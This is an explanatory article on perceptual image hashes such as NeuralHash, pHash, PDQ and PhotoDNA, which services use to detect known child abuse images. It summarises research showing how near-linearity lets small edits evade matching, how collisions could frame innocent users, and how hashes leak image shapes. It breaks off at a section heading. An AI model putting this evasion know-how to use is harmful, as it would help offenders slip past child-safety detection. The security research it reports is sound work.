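# The approximate linearity of perceptual hashes: evasion, near-collisions, leakage and defences

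## What a perceptual hash is and what it should guarantee

A perceptual hash is a function that turns an image into a short code, so that similar-looking images get the same code or nearby ones. Online services use these codes to recognise known pictures, even after someone has resized, compressed or recoloured them. The best-known application is the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A service computes the hash of each uploaded picture and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. The service never has to possess the illegal images, which in most cases it could not lawfully do.

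In 2021 Apple presented NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that would run on customers' phones and computers. Apple later dropped the plan, but researchers had already begun to study the function. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, found that its output changes almost in a straight line as one picture fades into another. They called this approximate linearity and argued that a secure hash should not behave this way.

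Like a perceptual hash, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 maps a file of any size to a short code and always gives the same output for the same input. But flipping one bit of the file changes about half of the 256 output bits, in no predictable pattern. Software publishers rely on this to let users check that a download arrived intact, and websites store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves. The same sensitivity makes cryptographic hashes unsuitable for finding pictures, because saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes its bytes and gives it an unrelated SHA-256 hash, even though no viewer would notice a difference.

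Perceptual hashes lack that sensitivity by design. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* lists copyright enforcement, the detection of CSAM and terrorist content, and biometric authentication among the uses of these hashes. An older generation, including Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA, relies on hand-designed image-processing steps. NeuralHash belongs to a newer group in which a neural network learns what to measure.

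There is no agreed definition of "similar-looking". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel judge similarity by eye. They count two images as similar if they differ only by small shifts in brightness, contrast or colour; slight rotations or distortions; compression, lower resolution or a watermark that leaves the scene visible; or minor noise and blur. In their view, no existing mathematical metric covers all of this. Bhatia and Meng define two images as semantically similar if some distance d between them is at most a threshold ε, but they leave the choice of d open. This choice matters because a hash that fails under one measure of similarity may pass under another.

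### From photograph to 96 bits

NeuralHash, like perceptual hashes in general, first resizes the image to fixed dimensions and rescales its pixel values to a fixed range. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give 360 by 360 pixels and a range from −1 to 1 as typical figures. Two copies of a photograph at different resolutions therefore become almost the same grid of numbers.

The grid then goes into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect edges, textures and larger shapes. NeuralHash's network derives from MobileNet, a design compact enough to run on a phone, and outputs a list of 128 numbers called the feature vector. Contrastive training rewarded the network for giving nearby vectors to altered copies of one picture and distant vectors to unrelated pictures. Apple (2021), in a review of the system's security, stressed that the network had never been trained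 on CSAM and could not recognise such material in new images. It was designed only to tell whether one image was really the same as another.

The last stage multiplies the feature vector by a fixed 96 × 128 matrix of random numbers. Each row yields one number, which a step function turns into a bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. Geometrically, each row defines a hyperplane, which divides the 128-dimensional space in two as a line divides a sheet of paper, and the bit records which side the feature vector is on.

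A toy version with two features and four planes shows what this does. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 1), and a picture has the feature vector (3, 1). The four products are 3, 1, 1 and −2, so the hash is 1110. Brightening the picture a little moves the feature vector to (2.8, 1.2), and the products become 2.8, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.6. All four have changed, but none has changed sign, so the hash is still 1110. A heavier edit moves the vector to (2.2, 1.3). The third product drops to −0.4, its bit flips, and the hash becomes 1100.

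The hash absorbs small changes because each bit records only which side of a plane the vector is on, not how far away it is. But a vector very close to a plane can cross it after a tiny change, and with 96 planes, a vector will often be close to some of them.

### How Apple meant to use it

In August 2021, Apple published a plan for client-side scanning, in which the user's own device would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store. The list of known child sexual abuse images would come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material, and from other child safety organisations. To guard against a government adding other pictures to the list, Apple would keep only hashes that at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted. Apple would encrypt the list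 and ship it inside the operating system.

For each photograph, the device would compute the NeuralHash and wrap the result of the comparison and a small version of the picture in an encrypted "safety voucher". The comparison used private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals which items two parties have in common and hides the rest. The device would not learn whether a photograph matched. Apple's servers could not open any voucher until an account had passed a threshold number of matches, and Apple expected to use an initial threshold of 30. After that, a second, independent perceptual hash on the server would check the small versions of the matching pictures, and human reviewers would look at them before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

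Apple chose the figure of 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. As a safety margin, it then assumed a higher rate of one in a million. (Apple called this margin two orders of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of 33.) At the assumed rate, a library of five million photographs would produce five false matches on average, and the probability of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion.

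That calculation assumes that accidental matches are independent, but people's photo libraries contain long runs of similar pictures, often of the same few faces. If one of these pictures matches by accident, others may well do the same. The second hash and the human reviewers would still check the matches before such an account was reported.

### Comparing two hashes

The simplest way to compare two hashes of equal length is to count the positions in which they differ. If d is that count and n is the length, the Hamming similarity is 1 − d/n, the share of positions in which the hashes agree. In the toy example, 1110 and 1100 have a Hamming similarity of 0.75. Two random 96-bit hashes agree in about 48 positions, which gives a similarity of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A score of 0.5 indicates no relation, and 0.7 is about four standard deviations above chance.

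Bhatia and Meng define their measure this way in words, as one minus the normalised Hamming distance, but the formula they print is the cosine of the angle between the two hashes, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The two measures can differ because the cosine does not count shared zeros. For example, 1000 and 0100 agree in two of four positions, so their Hamming similarity is 0.5, but their cosine is 0. The measures are equal when both hashes contain exactly as many ones as zeros. Random-looking hashes nearly do, so the slip hardly affects the baseline of 0.5.

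The choice between cosine and Hamming similarity would matter in the experiments where the bits are −1 and 1. There, two unrelated hashes have a cosine of around 0, and their Hamming similarity, which equals (1 + cosine)/2, is around 0.5. Bhatia and Meng still put chance level at 0.5 in those experiments, so they presumably computed Hamming similarity.

A matching rule turns the comparison into a yes or a no. Under exact matching, two images match only if their hashes are identical. Under threshold matching, they match if the distance between their hashes is below a set limit. PhotoDNA needs a threshold because an altered copy's hash is close to the original's but seldom equal to it. Caudill (2021) pointed out that NeuralHash aims for identical hashes instead, which simplifies the comparison and allows it to run under encryption.

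Matching within a threshold catches more altered copies than exact matching, but accidental matches increase quickly as the threshold rises. There are 96 codes that differ from a given 96-bit hash in one bit, 4,560 that differ in two and 142,880 that differ in three. Allowing up to three differing bits would therefore accept 147,537 codes for each entry on the list, instead of one. Even an ideal random hash would then produce accidental matches roughly 147,500 times as often as with exact matching.

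Later papers disagree about which rule Apple had in mind. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that, according to Apple's published documents, near-collisions (hashes that are close without being equal) would also have counted as matches. Two of those documents suggest that only equal hashes would have counted. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a summary for the general public, states that a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy of an image "has the same hash". In the protocol described in *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021), the server holds a set X of hash values, and a photograph matches if its hash y is in X. If y is not in X, even if it differs from an entry by only one bit, the server should learn nothing about y.

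As the protocol paper describes it, the rule was exact equality, so a near-collision on its own would have triggered nothing. The protocol's full name may explain some of the confusion, because it includes the words "fuzzy" and "threshold", which both suggest tolerance for near misses. The threshold is the number of matching photographs in an account. The fuzziness comes from synthetic matches, which are dummy entries that the device mixes in so that the server cannot count the real ones too early.

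Requiring two hashes to be exactly equal is demanding when a neural network computes them. A developer who rebuilt NeuralHash warned that different Apple devices compute slightly different hashes for the same picture. Small rounding errors add up across the network's more than 200 layers. The security blog Educated Guesswork, which quoted the warning, considered this a minor operational problem that Apple could solve by making the computation consistent or by listing several variants of each hash.

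### The perceptual random oracle

Bhatia and Meng took their standard for a good hash from cryptography. Cryptographers often reason about a random oracle, an imaginary function that answers each new input with a fresh random string and each repeated input with the string it gave before. Bhatia and Meng adapted this to images. Their perceptual random oracle also repeats an old answer when the new image is merely similar to an earlier one:

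N(x) = N(x′) if some earlier image x′ satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε; otherwise N(x) is a random 96-bit string.

They expect NeuralHash to imitate this ideal by satisfying four properties. Neighbourhood consistency requires any two semantically similar images to have exactly the same hash. Without it, a person can evade detection by altering a listed image so that it still looks the same but no longer matches.

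Uniform hashing requires that the hashes of dissimilar images differ and look like independent random strings to anyone with realistic computing power. The expected Hamming similarity between two such hashes should exceed 0.5 by no more than a negligible amount. This strong requirement implies that the hashes of two different dog pictures should be no closer to each other than the hash of a dog picture is to the hash of a church picture. Otherwise the hash would carry information about what the picture shows.

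Weak non-invertibility means that an adversary given a target hash cannot produce any image with that hash. For an ideal 96-bit hash, trial and error would take around 2⁹⁶ attempts, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

Strong non-invertibility extends the protection to near misses. Luck alone can produce these, so the definition uses random search as a baseline. Suppose an adversary hashes n random images and keeps the one whose hash is closest to the target, and let s be the expected similarity of that hash. The property requires that no adversary with n queries does noticeably better than s on average. For an ideal 96-bit hash, s is about 0.67 for a thousand images and about 0.75 for a million. An adversary who averages 0.7 after a million queries has therefore done no better than random search, but one who averages 0.8 after a thousand has learned something about how the function works.

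Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give a similar list in more traditional terms. Accuracy means that similar images have similar, but not necessarily identical, hashes. Preimage resistance means that nobody should be able to infer meaningful information about an image from its hash. Collision resistance is a separate guarantee that it should be infeasible to find any two different-looking images with equal or very close hashes. This is harder to provide than protection for one given target, because the attacker can choose both images.

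Bhatia and Meng acknowledge that their goals are considerably stricter than those for other perceptual hashes, especially on privacy. They argue that the stricter goals are justified because the scanning happens on people's own devices, where false matches or leaks would greatly damage trust. Apple described a more modest aim, that visually similar images should have the same hash and different images should have different hashes. This does not require the hashes of different images to look random. Apple's design left much of the privacy protection to the encryption around the hash. A failure of uniform hashing is therefore a reason not to expose the hashes, but it does not by itself show that Apple's servers could have read them.

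### Why the properties pull against each other

Neighbourhood consistency and uniform hashing cannot both hold for every pair of images. Suppose a photograph of a face fades into one of a tree over a thousand frames, so slowly that no two successive frames look different. Under neighbourhood consistency, each frame has the same hash as the next, so the face and the tree share a hash, which violates uniform hashing. If the face and the tree have different hashes, then at least one pair of successive frames must also have different hashes, even though no viewer can tell them apart.

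The perceptual random oracle has the same problem. Suppose someone queries it on the face and the tree, receives two unrelated hashes, and then queries the frames in between, working inward from both ends. Eventually they reach a frame that is similar to earlier frames with two different hashes, and the definition does not determine which one to return. The definition is therefore inconsistent as a specification for a function someone could build, although it is still a useful standard for images that are far apart.

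At best, a real function could divide the space of images into regions, each with its own code, and give unrelated codes to regions that share a border. Small edits would then change the hash only for images near a border. Bhatia and Meng describe much the same ideal for a slow fade, in which the similarity between successive frames should jump between 1 and about 0.5.

NeuralHash has regions too, but neighbouring regions have codes that are too similar. When a feature vector crosses one hyperplane, only one of the 96 bits changes, so the distance between two codes reflects how far apart the two pictures' feature vectors are. This helps the hash tolerate small alterations, but it helps anyone trying to learn about a hidden picture from its code just as much. It is also why a steady fade changes the hash at an almost steady rate.

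Non-invertibility also conflicts with the purpose of the function. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that it is trivial to find a second image with the same hash if it may look identical to the first, because designers built the function to give such images the same hash. The guarantee can only protect against someone who has no copy of the picture. Even a perfect perceptual hash lets someone confirm a guess about which photograph it came from. They can hash any version of the photograph, in any size or format, and compare. With a cryptographic hash, this test requires the identical file.

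A longer code would reduce accidental collisions, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that it would also carry more information about the image. I see no way to avoid that trade-off as long as the code is visible.

### What the attacker holds

Security researchers distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read their hashes. A white-box attack uses the function's design or parameters. With a neural network, this usually means computing gradients, which show how each pixel should change to push the output in a chosen direction. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used gradients to attack NeuralHash. They also showed that ordinary edits such as rotation and cropping, which require no inside knowledge, can change its hashes.

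Bhatia and Meng assume a black-box attacker with limited computing power and unlimited queries. They chose this more restricted setting because researchers generally accept that gradient attacks work on almost any neural network, so another successful one would reveal little about NeuralHash. An attack that works without gradients suggests a flaw in the structure of the hash. This is a good reason to use black-box attacks to diagnose flaws, but the setting describes the actual danger less well, because client-side scanning gives the attacker the hash function.

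A company that scans pictures on its own servers can keep its hash function secret, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. It can do none of this when the hash is computed on the user's device, because the code and the network's parameters have to be there, and the device's owner can run them as often as they like without anyone noticing. Apple presented this openness as an advantage, writing that NeuralHash would be part of the signed operating system, the same for all users, so that outside researchers could check what it did.

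In August 2021, before the planned launch of Apple's CSAM detection, the developer Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Another user soon produced a collision, two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the version it intended for CSAM detection. That offered limited reassurance, because the final version would also have shipped to every device. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later extracted the network and the matrix from an iPhone with firmware 16.2 and concluded that the design cannot be kept secret with client-side scanning.

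An attacker with access to the device could not have used it to read Apple's list of known hashes, learn whether a photograph had matched, or run the second hash, which was only on the server. These protections matter less against evasion than against false matches. A person who wants to evade detection only has to see that a picture's hash has changed, and the function on the device is enough for that. Making a harmless picture match requires knowing a hash on the list, and the picture would then still have to get past the second hash and the reviewers.

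Apple never put the system into service. MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) reported that Apple dropped the detection tool in December 2022, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data". The child safety group Heat Initiative later demanded that Apple detect and remove CSAM from iCloud. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) covered the reply, in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, defended the withdrawal.

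Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices and that Apple has not said what it is now used for. A new version appears to have reached macOS in early 2024, again without an official explanation. In their tests, its false-match rate was very close to the old version's.

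## Hand-built hashes: pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA

NeuralHash's approximate linearity is surprising because a neural network is not a linear function. In many older hashes, the same behaviour follows from the design. Engineers chose each processing step by hand, and most steps only add and subtract pixel values. pHash, which is often used to find duplicate pictures, works this way, and so does PDQ, which Facebook modelled on pHash and released in 2019. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for detecting CSAM, is more complicated, and nobody published an exact mathematical description of it until 2026.

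### A hash of four pixels

A picture of four pixels is enough to show how a linear hash behaves. Arrange the pixels in a square, with x1 and x2 in the top row and x3 and x4 below them, and let larger numbers stand for brighter pixels. The toy hash computes three numbers and turns each into a bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise:

(x1 + x2) − (x3 + x4)

(x1 + x3) − (x2 + x4)

(x1 + x4) − (x2 + x3)

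The first bit records whether the top row is brighter than the bottom row, and the second whether the left column is brighter than the right. The third records whether the diagonal from the top left is brighter than the other diagonal. For image A, with pixels (9, 6, 3, 1), the differences are 11, 5 and 1, so the hash is 111. For image B, with pixels (1, 4, 8, 8), they are −11, −3 and −3, so the hash is 000.

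Adding the same amount to all four pixels leaves the three numbers unchanged, and doubling every pixel doubles the numbers without changing their signs. This small function therefore tolerates changes in brightness and contrast, which is part of what a perceptual hash should do.

As A fades into B, each pixel equals a times its value in A plus (1 − a) times its value in B, where a is A's share of the blend. The three numbers are sums and differences of pixels, so they blend in the same proportion. The first becomes 11a − 11(1 − a), or 22a − 11, which reaches zero at a = 0.5. The second becomes 8a − 3 and reaches zero at a = 0.375, and the third becomes 4a − 3 and reaches zero at a = 0.75.

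| A's share | The three numbers | Hash | Hamming similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11, 5, 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.6, 3.4, 0.2 | 111 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.2, 1.8, −0.6 | 110 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | −2.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 010 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | −6.6, −1.4, −2.2 | 000 | 0 |
| 0.0 | −11, −3, −3 | 000 | 0 |

As A's share a falls, the bits flip at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375, each exactly once. For any two pictures, each bit flips at most once. If one of the numbers is p for A and q for B, its value in the blend is ap + (1 − a)q, which is a straight line when plotted against a. If p and q have opposite signs, the line crosses zero once, at a = q/(q − p), and the bit flips there. If they have the same sign, the bit never changes.

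So no bit flips back during the fade. Every bit of the blend's hash matches A's hash or B's, so its distances from those two hashes always add up to the distance between them. The hash moves from one to the other by a shortest route, and anyone who knows p and q can calculate every step in advance. With SHA-256, knowing the hashes of two files doesn't help predict the hash of a blend of them.

A three-bit hash changes in three coarse steps, but with a few hundred bits, each step is small. If the points where bits flip are also well spread out, a graph of similarity against blending share looks like a slope.

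### The cosine transform

pHash and PDQ apply the same idea to larger grids through the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns vary slowly from one side of the picture to the other, and others are fine ripples. The transform gives each pattern a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. JPEG compression uses the DCT too, because the slow patterns carry most of what makes a picture recognisable.

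For a picture X of k by k pixels, the table of coefficients is

C = M X Mᵀ, where M_ij = √(2/k) · Λ_i · cos[(π/k)(j + ½)i].

Here i and j run from 0 to k − 1, Λ_i is 1/√2 for i = 0 and 1 otherwise, and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. M depends only on the size of the grid, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of the pixels, with the same weights for every picture. Transforming a blend of pictures therefore gives the same blend of their transforms. For k = 2, the formula gives half the sum of the four pixels and half of each of the three numbers in the toy hash, so the toy hash is, up to scale, a two-by-two cosine transform without the average brightness.

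*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) describes how pHash and PDQ use the transform. pHash converts a picture to grey, blurs it, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and computes the coefficients. It keeps an 8 by 8 block of low-frequency coefficients, so 1,024 pixels become 64 numbers. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and keeps a 16 by 16 block, so 4,096 pixels become 256 numbers. Both skip the first row and column of coefficients, which include the average brightness. They then find the median of the numbers they kept and write 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest.

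Apart from rounding, every step before the median is linear. The median depends on the picture, so a bit of pHash or PDQ can flip twice during a fade, which is impossible in the toy hash. Suppose a hash keeps three coefficients, and they change from (0, −1, 1) to (0, 1, −3). The first coefficient stays at 0. It starts as the median, so its bit is 0. A quarter of the way through, the third coefficient falls below 0, so the first is now the largest and its bit becomes 1. Halfway through, the second coefficient rises above 0, so the first is the median again and its bit returns to 0. Double flips should be uncommon, since the coefficients have both signs and their median will usually stay near zero.

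aHash and dHash, two simpler functions that Jain and colleagues also tested, follow the toy hash's rule exactly. aHash shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels and compares each one with their mean. dHash shrinks it to a 9 by 8 grid and compares neighbouring columns. A pixel minus the mean is a weighted sum of pixels, as is the difference between two neighbours, and in both cases the bit depends on which side of zero the result falls.

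### The smallest change that moves the hash

Jain and colleagues used the linearity of the cosine transform, together with a property called orthogonality, to work out how little a picture has to change before it escapes a match. They did this for the coefficients themselves, before the median turns them into bits. Write the pixels of the shrunken picture as one long list x, and combine the transform and the selection of coefficients into a single matrix A, so that the coefficients are Ax. If someone adds a change δ to the picture, the coefficients move by

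A(x + δ) − Ax = Aδ.

The picture x has dropped out of the equation. How far the coefficients move depends only on the change, whatever the picture shows.

Orthogonality means that the rows of A are at right angles to one another, and here each row also has length 1. Multiplying δ by such a matrix preserves the part of δ that consists of the retained wave patterns and removes everything else. The result can never be longer than δ itself:

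‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. To move the coefficients by a distance T, an attacker must therefore change the picture by at least T. A change that consists only of retained patterns needs exactly T. This is the sense in which the white-box attacks are optimal: the bound covers every possible change, so no cleverer method could get below it.

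Two changes of the same size can affect the toy hash differently. For image A, the third number is only 1. Lowering the first and last pixels by 0.25 and raising the other two by 0.25 gives (8.75, 6.25, 3.25, 0.75). The third number is now 0, so its bit flips. Raising all four pixels by 0.25 changes the picture by the same amount but does not affect the hash.

This also explains why a hash can withstand everyday damage yet be easy to attack. pHash and PDQ both keep one in 16 wave patterns. Random noise spreads evenly over all the patterns, so on average only a sixteenth of its squared length reaches the retained coefficients, and they move about a quarter as far as the picture. A change of the same size that uses only the retained patterns moves the coefficients four times as far. Good results on noisy copies are therefore weak evidence that a hash can resist a deliberate attack.

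The proof covers only the transform on the shrunken grid, with Euclidean distance between unrounded coefficients. It does not cover the median step, the Hamming distance between finished hashes or the shrinking of the original photograph. Pixels cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, which rules out some of the ideal changes. Jain and colleagues tried two ways of finding a minimal change within these limits, which succeeded on 98.7% and 66.3% of 1,000 images.

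Their black-box attack succeeded on all 1,000. In 96% of cases, the change it made was at most twice the theoretical minimum. Hiding the design of such a hash therefore gives little protection if attackers can still read its outputs.

### What the black-box test measured

The main experiment covered aHash, dHash, pHash, PDQ and a version of pHash without the final conversion to bits. Jain and colleagues took the pictures from ImageNet and removed those with faces. In each of ten rounds, they drew 100,000 pictures to stand in for a list of prohibited images and tried to alter 1,000 of them. They used four matching thresholds per hash. They considered the lower two typical of real use and thought the upper two would probably cause too many false alarms.

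An attempt counted as a success if the altered image's hash differed from the original's by more than the threshold. Every attempt succeeded except on one image, whose aHash stayed within the threshold in one of the rounds. The figure of more than 99.9% in the paper's abstract comes from this result.

The result assumes conditions that favour the attacker, who has the original picture, can hash unlimited altered versions and sees each hash in full. The attacker also knows the threshold and how the system measures distance. Client-side scanning would let an attacker compute and read hashes this way. Knowing the threshold is a stronger assumption, but Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker could estimate it and aim well beyond the likely value with little drawback.

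The method allowed larger changes whenever smaller ones failed, so the success rate alone does not show that the altered pictures still looked the same. Jain and colleagues also measured the size of the change, as a root-mean-square average per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At the highest thresholds, a change of 0.10 was enough to succeed on 95.0% of images under dHash, 87.2% under aHash, 83.7% under pHash and 73.3% under PDQ. Smaller changes were generally enough at lower thresholds.

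Jain and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, which seems too strong. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.10 is about 25 levels. A viewer might miss that as gentle shading across a busy scene but would probably notice it as blotches on a clear sky. A computed measure of perceptual distance gave similar results, and the subject of each published example remains recognisable. This is better evidence that the content survives than that nobody could see the difference. They also observe that PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

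Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*. They found that PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash all resist black-box attacks under realistic constraints, including limits on distortion. The two results are compatible if the disagreement is about how much visible damage an attacker will accept. An attacker who needs only a recognisable copy, which is often enough for evasion, may succeed where one who wants a flawless copy fails.

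### Why a looser threshold does not solve it

A service could respond by accepting matches at a greater distance, but this would cause more false alarms. With a list of 100,000 images, the highest thresholds in the experiment wrongly flagged between 14.8% and 73.0% of unrelated pictures, depending on the hash. Jain and colleagues estimated that the highest pHash threshold would have produced around 3.3 billion false alarms a day on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017.

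Even at the lowest thresholds, the hashes flagged more than 0.1% of unrelated pictures, which would be over four million a day on WhatsApp. This lower estimate is less convincing, because hashes with such different lengths and designs are unlikely to make mistakes at almost the same rate. With a list of 500,000 images, pHash and PDQ each flagged 0.59%, while dHash and the unconverted pHash each flagged 0.55%. Jain and colleagues assumed that no two pictures in ImageNet look alike, but more likely the collection contains duplicates, which the hashes matched correctly. Duplicates cannot explain the steep rise at higher thresholds, however, so the case against loosening the threshold still stands.

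Adding altered pictures to the list does not help much either. Jain and colleagues produced 50 altered versions of each of 100 images and compared their hashes. The hashes of an image's altered versions were typically about the threshold distance from one another, so they were scattered around the original's hash instead of clustered together. A list entry for one version would miss many of the others.

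They also considered a rule like Apple's, which acts only after an account has collected a certain number of matches. In their model, two users each send 1,000 pictures. One user's pictures are all innocent, while the other's include 100 illegal images, all altered. The two users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. Counting matches works only if illegal images match more often than innocent ones, and the alterations had removed that difference. The rule would still be useful against offenders who forget to alter some of their pictures or don't know how, whom the model does not cover.

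Another idea is to use a secret selection of DCT coefficients. Jain and colleagues expect this to fail because their black-box attack worked without that information. A secret selection would also make the hash less reliable, since pHash and PDQ already use the coefficients that matter most. Longer hashes might make a looser threshold workable, but they would reduce privacy somewhat.

### PhotoDNA's hidden design

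Jain and colleagues did not test PhotoDNA. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA* page, Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed the hash in 2009, and it has helped detect millions of images of child exploitation. Microsoft offers it free to qualified organisations and the police but has never released the full design.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) had given a respectable argument for that secrecy in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, which showed that hand-built hashes are as vulnerable to gradient attacks as neural ones. When they knew the function, they could give almost any picture exactly the same hash as another by making tiny changes to it. According to Jain and colleagues, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer concluded that perceptual hashing algorithms should stay secret.

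PhotoDNA was never fully secret, because forensic software includes it and a copy of its program library leaked. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a likely outline from the available information. The function converts a picture to grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks of 6 by 6 pixels. Within each block, it measures how brightness changes from pixel to pixel and adds up horizontal increases, horizontal decreases, vertical increases and vertical decreases separately. The four sums from each block give 144 numbers between 0 and 255, with larger sums apparently counted as 255.

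Steinebach hashed simple shapes to see how the numbers relate to a picture. For one shape, every number was 0 except in the two middle rows of blocks, where the third of the four sums was 255. Inverting the shape moved the 255s to the fourth sum in the same blocks. Someone who knows the layout can tell from such a hash where the edge is and which side is brighter. The values for real photographs are more varied but far from random. Across 160,000 photographs, they averaged about 64, whereas evenly distributed values would average 127.5, and they tended to be higher in the middle of the picture than at the margins.

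Unlike the cosine transform, a function like this is not linear, because it adds up increases and decreases separately. Suppose a block contains only two horizontal changes in brightness, which are 6 and −2 in picture A, and −2 and 6 in picture B. The sum of the increases is 6 in both. As A fades into B, this sum falls linearly from 6 to 4, stays at 4 through the middle half of the fade, and rises linearly back to 6. It bends where one of the changes switches sign. Such a function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight sections joined at bends.

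The value in this example returns to where it began, so the rule that nothing flips back does not hold for PhotoDNA. But within each straight section, small changes have the same predictable effect as in pHash.

### The 2026 reconstruction

In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) replaced the presumed outline of PhotoDNA with an exact mathematical description. They call their function Alleged PhotoDNA because they cannot prove that it is the same as Microsoft's, but its outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images.

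They found PhotoDNA's hash function to be piecewise linear and differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradients needed for white-box attacks. They also found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A reddish pixel with the values (200, 50, 50) and a grey one with (100, 100, 100) both add up to 300, so PhotoDNA treats them as the same. The hash therefore stays the same under some colour changes that any viewer would notice. Ordinary greyscale conversion also reduces three values to one, but it matches what people see better than a plain sum does because it gives green the most weight and blue the least, in line with the eye's sensitivity.

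Another weakness is that pictures whose hash is all zeros are trivial to find. In Steinebach's outline, a blank picture would have this hash because it has no changes in brightness to add up.

Deryck and colleagues used these properties to attack both their own function and PhotoDNA. They produced exact collisions between pictures of good visual quality. They also produced second preimages, where the attacker starts from a given picture and finds a different-looking one with the same hash. The pictures looked even better when they accepted hashes that were close but not identical. PhotoDNA matches hashes within a threshold, so a close hash is often enough for a false match.

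The large number of possible collisions is less surprising given how much smaller the function's output is than its input. If Steinebach's outline is right, PhotoDNA reduces the 676 grey pixels of a shrunken picture to 144 numbers, so wherever the function is linear, there are at least 532 independent ways to change the shrunken picture without changing the hash. In separate work, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that PhotoDNA also gives nearly equal hashes to some unaltered photographs.

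Deryck and colleagues report that an attacker can easily evade detection by making a high-quality copy that looks identical to the original but has a distant hash. All their attacks succeeded at or close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier work, they say, needed hours on parallel machines and achieved only near-collisions. The paper is a preprint, but anyone with access to PhotoDNA can easily check its attacks, since verifying a claimed collision only requires checking that two hashes are equal.

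Where the attack runs matters more than its speed. Companies have mostly used PhotoDNA on their own servers, where they control access to it. An attacker with an exact copy of the function can run the whole attack on their own computer and send only the finished picture. This removes much of the advantage of keeping the hash on a server rather than on users' devices.

Deryck and colleagues warn that an attacker could incriminate someone by sending them harmless pictures whose hashes are close to those of illegal pictures. Client-side scanning could make suitable target hashes easier to obtain if it puts a large, unencrypted database of them on every device.

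### Recovering shapes from a hash

In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye trained a machine-learning model to reconstruct images from their PhotoDNA hashes. The reconstructions showed rough body shapes and faces, although Microsoft had assured users that a PhotoDNA hash is "not reversible" and that nobody could use it to recreate an image.

Steinebach raised a fair objection to this kind of evidence. A model trained on many photographs learns what people usually look like and may fill in details that the hash does not contain. A plausible face in the output could therefore reflect the training photographs more than the hidden one.

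Deryck and colleagues also recovered rough shapes, using the mathematical techniques from their collision attacks. These techniques work from the equations of the hash function, so the shapes are much less likely to come from what a model learned from other photographs. The researchers conclude that their result disproves Microsoft's claim.

A PhotoDNA hash is irreversible in the sense that nobody can recover the original photograph from its 144 numbers, because many different pictures share each hash. But it can still reveal the picture's composition. The 144 numbers take up 1,152 bits, 12 times the length of a NeuralHash, and if the layout is as Steinebach described, they form a coarse map of the edges in the picture. In a list of CSAM hashes, even a rough outline of a victim's body is sensitive information, so organisations that share PhotoDNA hashes on the understanding that they reveal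 nothing should treat them as confidential.

### Microsoft's response

The security news site CyberInsider reported that the researchers had coordinated with Microsoft before publishing. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The researchers withheld some details for safety reasons.

Microsoft has confirmed that some of the attacks work against its current version of PhotoDNA, though CyberInsider does not specify which. Identical outputs on test images had not been enough to establish this, because the current version could still have differed in a way that would stop the attacks.

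## The blending experiment on NeuralHash and why its output is nearly linear

pHash follows a fade predictably by design. NeuralHash's features come from a neural network with more than 200 layers, which could in principle respond to a fade in almost any way. Bhatia and Meng blended pairs of photographs to find out what it does.

### What happens to the hash during a fade

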